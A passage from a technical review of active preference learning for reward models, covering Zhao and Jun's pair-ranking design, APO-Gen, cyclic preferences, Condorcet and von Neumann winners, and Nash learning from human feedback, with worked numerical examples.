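Zhao and Jun object that the worst-case gap depends only on the worst context, that none of the bounds proved for it reflect how hard the particular problem is, and that it doesn't take into account the order of responses below the best one. Their alternative starts with a pool of response pairs, each with a feature difference z, and assumes the BTL model with a linear reward and no exact ties. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must correctly predict the preferred response in every pair.

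The design they derive uses the position of each confidence interval as well as its width. After T labels, the standard error of an estimated reward difference is √(zᵀH⁻¹z/T), where H is the information matrix per label. The estimate has the right sign if its error is smaller than the true difference, |z·θ*|. The best shares of labels therefore minimise

max over z of [ zᵀ H⁻¹ z / (z·θ*)² ].

The minimum, ρ*, measures how hard the problem is, and the number of labels needed is roughly ρ* times a logarithm. For a single pair with one feature of length 1, ρ* is 2.4 when the reward difference is 2 and about 400 when it is 0.1.

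Dividing by the difference corrects much, but not all, of APO's tendency to query pairs whose order is already clear. In the earlier example of two unrelated prompts with reward differences of 1 and 6, APO put about six of 500 labels on the prompt with the smaller difference. This design would put about 156 there, enough to make an error very unlikely. The other 344 would still go to the prompt with the larger difference, because the design requires estimating the size of that difference as well as its sign.

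Since the learner doesn't know θ*, the algorithm works in rounds. It first estimates θ* using labels from a G-optimal design. Each round then computes a new design, collects labels and drops the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly above the current precision level, which halves each round. After the last round, it collects a fresh label for every comparison made in those rounds and fits the final reward model to the fresh labels, because the confidence bound holds only if the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the labels.

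### Upper and lower bounds on the number of labels

Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, the algorithm ranks every pair correctly using at most order ρ* + d²κ labels, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ at the true reward differences. They also prove that any method that is reliable on all problems of this kind needs at least (8/κ) · ρ* · log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average. If the largest reward difference is 2, 8/κ is 0.84, so the ρ* term is close to the best possible. If the largest difference is 10, 8/κ is about 0.0004, and the two bounds are thousands of times further apart.

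When no pair is very close, the d²κ terms can dominate. For a problem with 100 pairs, 15 features, reward differences up to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the initial phase requires more than six million labels, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in their simulation of such a problem.

They also propose a simpler rule for practical use, which queries the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty. This uncertainty is half the width of the confidence interval minus the absolute value of the estimated difference. For the two intervals in the earlier criticism of APO, 1 to 9 and −0.5 to 1.5, the remaining uncertainties are −1 and 0.5, so the rule picks the second pair.

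They compare this rule with APO on d unrelated pairs. All but one have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. APO spreads its labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, while the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, APO needs about 56 times as many labels.

If the goal is instead a worst-case gap of at most 0.1, the learner can get the close pair wrong and only has to get the other 99 right. By the same calculation, APO then needs a little over half as many labels as the new rule, which uses about 44% of its labels on the close pair. Which rule is better depends on whether it is acceptable for the policy to pick a response that loses 52.5% of its duels.

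### The experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Gemma 2, a small language model, to turn each response into features, then fitted a linear reward to those features in batches of 50 labels. Over 50 random splits of the data, the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection, APO and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later. Uncertainty sampling, which queries the pair with the smallest estimated difference, started slowly but almost caught up.

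In another test, the reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The new rule did better than all five alternatives with both judges and at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

These results support the rule but not specifically the goal of ranking every pair, because accuracy on held-out pairs and the average score of a chosen response are both averages. The simulation measured that goal more directly by counting how many pairs each method could rank with confidence. It had 60 easy pairs and 40 with reward differences below 0.1. A practical version of the design algorithm confidently ranked more pairs than the alternatives at about 10,000 and at 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other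 methods because it concentrated on the close pairs and neglected the features that mattered for the easy ones.

### Does the worst-case gap ignore difficulty?

The objection about difficulty applies to the existing proofs more than to the measure. Let Δ be the smallest difference in reward between the best and second-best response on any prompt. A policy's gap on a prompt is either zero or at least Δ, so once every estimated reward difference is accurate to within less than Δ, the worst-case gap is zero. Easier problems, where Δ is larger, reach that point with fewer labels. With 100 features and reward differences up to 2, the leading term of APO's bound falls to 0.5 at about 380,000 labels. If the best response to every prompt beats the second-best by more than 0.5, the policy then makes no mistakes, ignoring logarithms and constants as before.

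If the pool contains every pair of responses to each prompt, a learner that ranks all the pairs correctly has also found the best response to every prompt. In that case, the bound on the number of labels in Zhao and Jun's theorem is also an instance-dependent guarantee of a zero worst-case gap. The guarantee is wasteful because it covers every pair. With 30 responses to a prompt, there are 435 pairs, and only 29 of them involve the best response.

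In a large pool, Δ will usually be tiny. If the differences between the top two responses to 10,000 prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest will be around 0.0001, and no realistic number of labels would make every choice correct. The worst-case gap can still be small, because picking the second-best response on such a prompt loses only 0.0001. Under a criterion that requires the right order, that choice is still a failure, and an exact tie makes the criterion impossible to meet.

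Similar results exist for the average gap, which a few close decisions increase only slightly. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that only a small share of prompts have a best response that barely beats its rivals. The clearer the winners are, the faster their bound shrinks as labels are added. For a neural reward model with 20 inputs and a reward function of moderate smoothness (2 on their scale), halving the bound takes 2^36 times as many labels without this assumption, and close to 2^12 (about 4,000) times as many in the most favourable case.

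Brunskill and colleagues describe an algorithm that adapts to difficulty differently, by eliminating policies clearly worse than others. In their construction with rare contexts, choosing the contexts reduces the bound on the algorithm's number of observations by a factor of order d. But it must keep a list of all remaining policies. With three doses and 5,700 patients, the initial list would have 3^5,700 entries, a number with about 2,700 digits, so nobody could run it. Zhao and Jun's design avoids this problem by working with individual pairs.

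### Does the order below the top matter?

The order of the responses below the top one doesn't affect a policy that always plays its top response, but it matters when developers use the reward model in other ways. Suppose a reward model gives the careful answer about the South African president 2.0, "Jacob Zuma" 1.5 and the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" 1.0. The policy that picks the highest-scoring answer has a gap of zero. But if a language model generates only the last two answers, the reward model picks "Jacob Zuma", which is 1.9 worse than "Cyril Ramaphosa".

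The usual form of RLHF has the same weakness, because the trained model samples its answers. With equal starting probabilities and a penalty strength of 1, a model trained on these scores would answer "Jacob Zuma" 31% of the time, compared with 7% for a model trained on the true rewards.

Preventing this requires accurate estimates of the reward differences, not just a correct order. If the scores were 2.0 for the careful answer, 1.9 for the bare name and 1.8 for "Jacob Zuma", every pair would be in the right order, but the trained model would still answer "Jacob Zuma" 30% of the time.

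To bound the worst-case gap, APO's proof first bounds the error in these estimates for every comparison in the pool. If that error is at most 0.1, the fitted reward correctly orders every pair of responses that differ by more than 0.1, including pairs far worse than the best response. AE-Borda does not guarantee this, because it stops collecting labels on a poor response once that response can no longer be the best.

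A developer who can accept some misordered pairs needs only a bound on the average error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses a step like Markov's inequality to turn the average error into a lower bound on the share of correctly ordered pairs. If the squared error in reward differences averages e, then for any k > 0, that share is at least the share of pairs whose rewards differ by k or more, minus e/k². For example, if the average squared error is 0.01 and 95% of pairs have rewards at least 0.5 apart, at least 91% of pairs are in the right order.

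## Preferences without a reward model or a Condorcet winner

The guarantees for AE-Borda, APO and Neural-ADB assume that a latent reward generates the labels, but real preferences may not fit any reward. In an appendix to the APO paper, Das and colleagues present APO-Gen, which needs no reward but still assumes that every prompt has a Condorcet winner. If a prompt has none, the usual target is a random mixture of responses, chosen so that no single response beats the mixture.

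### APO-Gen

APO-Gen learns a preference function f*(x, a, b), the probability that response a beats response b to prompt x. It starts from a known class of such functions that contains f*. Without rewards, the shortfall has to be a probability, so Das and colleagues define the worst-case gap of a policy π as

max over x of [ max over a of f*(x, a, π(x)) − 1/2 ].

In the running example, "Jacob Zuma" loses to the careful answer 88% of the time, so its gap is 0.38. The bare name's gap is 0.025. No gap on this scale can exceed 0.5, so the scale hardly distinguishes bad responses from terrible ones. For example, reward gaps of 5 and 9 become 0.493 and 0.4999.

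Each round has four steps.

1. Fit the preference function to the labels by least squares. Treat every function in the class as plausible if its predictions for the labelled comparisons are close enough to those of the fit.
2. For every comparison, compute the uncertainty, which is the largest disagreement between any two plausible functions.
3. On each prompt, drop any response that loses to another remaining response by more than the uncertainty of that comparison. If only one response remains, stop querying the prompt.
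4. Query the most uncertain comparison between remaining responses to any one prompt.

After T labels, the policy answers each prompt with any of its remaining responses. Das and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most of order

√( d_E · log(N·T/δ) / T ),

up to further logarithms. N is the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class closely. The eluder dimension, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest list of comparisons in which each one can still surprise a learner who knows the answers to all the earlier ones.

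For a linear reward under the BTL model, the bound becomes κd/√T, which Das and colleagues describe as looser than APO's by a factor of √κ. APO's bound limits the gap in reward, while this one limits the gap in probability. The difference matters little for large budgets, because once the gap in probability is below 0.25, the gap in reward is at most 4.4 times as large.

The bound is useful only if labels on one prompt carry information about others. For example, if there are 10,000 prompts with four responses each and the 60,000 preference probabilities are unrelated, d_E and log N are both about 60,000. The bound then falls below 0.5 only after about 14 billion labels, even if we ignore the remaining logarithms.

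### The strongest rival and the Condorcet winner

The definition compares the policy's choice with whichever response beats it most often, but the proof bounds only the margin by which the choice loses to the Condorcet winner. These margins can be very different. Suppose a prompt has three responses:

- a beats b 51% of the time,
- c beats b 90% of the time,
- a beats c 99% of the time.

Response a is the Condorcet winner. A policy that picks b loses to a by only 0.01, but its gap under the definition is 0.40 because of c.

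APO-Gen can fail to eliminate b. Suppose the three comparisons are equally uncertain and the estimates are accurate. APO-Gen drops c as soon as the uncertainty falls below 0.49, the margin by which c loses to a. It would need an uncertainty below 0.40 to drop b for losing to c, but by then it has already dropped c. Only a can now eliminate b, which requires an uncertainty below 0.01. If a and b tied exactly, APO-Gen would never drop b, and a policy that picked b would have a gap of 0.40 however many labels the learner collected. The theorem therefore holds for the shortfall against the Condorcet winner but not for the gap as defined.

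The problem disappears under the BTL model because the response most likely to beat b is the one with the highest reward, which is also the Condorcet winner. The definition and the proof therefore refer to the same rival. More generally, the two rivals are the same whenever the Condorcet winner is the strongest opponent of every other response. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* calls this condition "arguably quite strong" and notes that even a total order of the arms doesn't guarantee it. In the example, the responses have the order a, c, b, but the condition fails.

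### The cost of finding a Condorcet winner

The same paper analyzes how many duels a learner needs to find the Condorcet winner in a single context if it knows only that one exists. One way to identify the winner is to check that it beats every other arm. Detecting a margin of Δ takes about 1/Δ² duels, ignoring constants and the required confidence, so showing that a beats b, where the margin is about 0.01, takes about 10,000 duels.

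A learner can also find the winner by showing that every other arm loses to some arm. Response b loses to c by 0.40, which takes about six duels to detect, but the learner has to find c first. If s of the K arms beat a given arm by Δ, the learner has to try about K/s opponents before it finds one of them. Doing this for every losing arm takes about K²/(sΔ²) duels. With 100 arms and a margin of 0.40, that is about 62,500 duels if each losing arm loses by that margin to one opponent, and 1,250 if it loses by that margin to 50.

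Up to logarithmic factors, the paper's algorithm needs as many duels as whichever of these two approaches needs fewer. A lower bound shows that no reliable algorithm can use far fewer duels on every arrangement of the same margins. In simulations with 100 to 900 arms, the number of duels the algorithm needed grew more slowly than for two earlier methods.

The algorithm looks for strong opponents among all the arms, including those it has already eliminated. Doing the same would fix APO-Gen's difficulty with b. Comparisons with a response that can no longer win can still show that another response loses, so APO-Gen should keep comparing b with c after ruling out c as the winner.

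However, a policy often doesn't need to find the exact winner. If only a beat b, picking b would result in a loss of just 0.01. The result also covers only one context, so a pool of unrelated prompts would multiply the number of comparisons needed.

### Cycles

Suppose three labellers rank a short answer, a detailed answer and a cautious answer:

| | Favourite | Middle | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
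| Anna | Short | Detailed | Cautious |
| Ben | Detailed | Cautious | Short |
| Chloe | Cautious | Short | Detailed |

Anna and Chloe prefer the short answer to the detailed one, Anna and Ben prefer the detailed answer to the cautious one, and Ben and Chloe prefer the cautious answer to the short one. Each answer loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner, even though each labeller's own preferences are consistent.

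Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when there are no cycles of this kind. Such a reward only has to give the higher score to the response in each pair that most labellers prefer, and doesn't have to follow the BTL model.

If three labellers each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. With more responses, cycles soon become almost certain. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

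Their theorem assumes at least three labellers, each with a strict ranking of all n responses drawn independently from a Luce model. In this model, every response has a positive weight. A labeller chooses each response as favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows.

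A Condorcet winner can exist even when other responses form a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with probabilities of 53%, 52% and 51%. A policy that picks the fourth response therefore has a gap of zero.

A separate theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also tends to zero as n grows, but much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n for three labellers, and the rate approaches 1/n for large odd panels. For three labellers and weights that differ by a factor of up to e², which corresponds to a reward range of 2, the upper bound on this probability falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10^15, even without the logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore gives no information for a list of 30 candidate responses.

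Both theorems describe the majorities within a fixed panel as the number of responses grows, but the population the panel is drawn from behaves differently. In the Luce model, a labeller picks i before j with probability equal to i's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the BTL model with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If a new labeller were drawn for every duel, the preferences would therefore follow BTL exactly, and the response with the largest weight would be a Condorcet winner. The cycles come from sampling error in a small panel.

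APO's theory assumes new, independent labels from the population, so Liu and colleagues' theorems don't contradict it. The theorems do matter for a developer who wants to satisfy one particular committee. A population's preferences can also be cyclic, for instance if a third of users agree with Anna, a third with Ben and a third with Chloe. The theorems don't show how common such populations are.

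### Evidence from search engines and chatbots

The best-known data without a Condorcet winner come from web search. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* cites MSLR-WEB10k, a public dataset for training search engines, as an example. The arms are rankers, or methods of ordering search results.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reports that, among random subsets drawn from the 136 rankers in the related MSLR data, the share with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew. The preferences came from a model of how people click on search results when they want general information about a broad topic, so the cycles may partly reflect that model.

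Some evidence from language models, by contrast, supports assuming a Condorcet winner. In *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) look for the cheapest way to find the best of several language models when some cost more to query than others. They assume a Condorcet winner exists and report validating this assumption on real-world datasets. Their experiments use Chatbot Arena votes on text, image generation, vision and search. The published extended abstract leaves the details of the validation to a longer version.

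Neither result tests APO-Gen's assumption that each prompt has a winning response. The arms in both cases are whole systems compared over many queries, and averaging over queries can create a cycle that no single query has. Suppose three prompts are equally common, and models A, B and C always rank in the order A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Each prompt has a clear winner, but overall A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three.

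Averaging over prompts can also hide cycles. If the models form a cycle on one prompt and the reverse cycle on another, the two cancel out, and a slight advantage for A on a third prompt makes A the overall winner. The Chatbot Arena result is therefore encouraging for choosing one model for everyone, but it doesn't show how many individual prompts have a Condorcet winner.

### The von Neumann winner

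Dudík and colleagues' solution is to let the policy choose at random. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over responses that beats or ties every single response at least half the time. The matching worst-case gap of a randomised policy is

max over x of [ max over b of P(b beats a response drawn from π in context x) − 1/2 ].

In a perfect three-way cycle, where each response always beats the next, any fixed choice has a gap of 0.5. An even mixture of the three has a gap of zero, because against any of them it wins a third of the time, loses a third, and ties a third by picking the same response.

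The weights need not be equal. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% of the time, and c beats a 70% of the time. The margins over 50% are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. In a three-way cycle, the weight of each response is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 1/7, b gets 2/7 and c gets 4/7. Against a, for example, this mixture loses 2/7 × 0.4 through b and gains 4/7 × 0.2 through c, and the two cancel.

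A von Neumann winner exists for any preferences. The proof uses a game in which two players each pick a distribution over responses. A player's payoff is the probability of winning the duel minus one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value v such that one player can guarantee a payoff of at least v and the other can hold that payoff to at most v. Since the players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, swapping them gives v = −v, so v is zero. Some distribution therefore guarantees a payoff of at least zero against every opponent, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

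If one response strictly beats all the others, it is the only von Neumann winner, so the new measure changes the target only on prompts with ties or without a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the optimal policy is random exactly when no Condorcet winner exists, and that it then mixes at least three responses. The mixtures may be small in practice, since among more than a million sets of rankers that Dudík and colleagues sampled, most von Neumann winners used one or three rankers, and none used more than five.

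The von Neumann winner also handles near-duplicates well, which matters for language models because they can phrase one answer in many ways. A simpler rule picks the Copeland winner, the response that wins the most duels. In a three-way cycle, each response wins one duel. If someone adds a paraphrase of a, the response that beats a wins two duels and becomes the only Copeland winner, although its quality has not changed. The von Neumann winner only splits a's weight between the two versions.

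A gap of zero is a weaker guarantee for a mixture than for a Condorcet winner. In the perfect cycle, every answer a user receives is one that some other answer would always beat. The guarantee applies only against a rival that must commit to one response before the mixture's answer is drawn, so a user who sees the alternatives may still be dissatisfied with that answer.

### Averages over prompts

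Nearly all work on von Neumann winners averages over contexts. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as an option in one large game, where a duel between two policies starts with a randomly drawn context. Their winner is a random mixture of policies that, on average, beats or ties every policy in a given class. This mixture can still do much worse than another policy on a rare prompt.

Their most label-efficient algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other. With K responses per prompt and M policies in the class, its average shortfall after T duels is of order √(K log M/T). But its running time grows in proportion to M, which may be huge. Two faster algorithms rely on software that finds the best policy for given losses. To reach an error of ε, one of them calls this software on the order of K⁶/ε⁴ times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For four responses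 and an error of 0.1, K⁶/ε⁴ is 41 million.

*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) uses a stricter measure, best-response regret. It compares the learner's two choices in each round with the best rival for that round's context, whereas Dudík and colleagues' regret allows only one rival policy for all rounds. The regret of Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm grows like √T if the true preference function lies in the class the learner fits. For preferences that are linear in d features, it is of order √(KdT).

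In *Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Contextual Dueling Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, Saha and Schapire (2025) extend this line of work to continuous action sets. They prove a regret bound of order √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, for an algorithm that fits ordinary regressions to stored data. They also measure best-response regret, in which the rival adapts to every context, but this regret is cumulative, so it doesn't bound the worst-case gap.

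Researchers at Google DeepMind applied the von Neumann winner to language models under the name Nash learning from human feedback. A neural network learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Two language models play against each other, each trying to produce the preferred response. The policy at the equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner if the training objective has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, but it usually includes one.

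In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study a simple way to train such a policy. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and each update makes the preferred one more likely and the other less likely, while a penalty pulls the model towards the reference model. Because the model is its own opponent, the opponent changes with every update, and training can become unstable if the penalty is weak. Tiapkin and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the model near its own recent version, and prove that training then converges whatever the strength of the first penalty. A practical version performed competitively on synthetic games and in training language models.

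Tiapkin and colleagues define a "worst-case" suboptimality that takes the worst case over rival policies but averages over prompts. It also includes the penalty, so a policy can be optimal by this measure and still lose most of its duels. Suppose a beats b 90% of the time, the reference model gives a only 1% of the time, and the penalty strength is 0.1. At the equilibrium, the odds of a are the reference odds multiplied by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, so the policy picks a only 36% of the time. Its suboptimality is zero by their definition, but a beats it 76% of the time, so its gap without the penalty is 0.26.

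| Measure | Rival | How it combines prompts |
|---|---|---|
| APO-Gen, as proved | The Condorcet winner for each prompt | Worst prompt |
| Contextual von Neumann winner | One policy from a given class | Average |
| Best-response regret | The best rival for each prompt that arrives | Sum over rounds |
| Nash learning | Any policy, less a penalty for leaving the reference model | Average |

If the class contains all policies, a rival policy can give the strongest response to every prompt, so the contextual measure is the average of the per-prompt gaps.

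### A worst-case bound without a Condorcet winner

The averaging isn't necessary. Combining APO-Gen's uncertainties with an argument that Dudík and colleagues use for estimated preferences gives a bound for the worst prompt that requires no Condorcet winner. Neither paper states this result, but the proof is short.

The learner can query the most uncertain comparison in the whole pool in every round, without eliminating any responses. After T rounds, it selects the fitted preference function from the round in which the largest uncertainty was smallest. Its policy on each prompt is a von Neumann winner for those fitted preferences.

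Under the fitted probabilities, no response beats this mixture more than half the time. If every fitted probability is within ε of the true one, no response has a true probability above 1/2 + ε of beating the mixture, so the gap is at most ε on every prompt. With high probability, ε is no larger than the average uncertainty of the queried comparisons, which shrinks at the same 1/√T rate as the bound for APO-Gen.

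This bound applies to the strongest rival, so it also covers the case of a, b and c in which APO-Gen fails. Computing the mixtures is easy, since each prompt requires only a small linear programme. Labelling is the main burden, because without elimination the learner keeps requesting comparisons between responses that have already been shown to be poor. The learner also still needs realizability.
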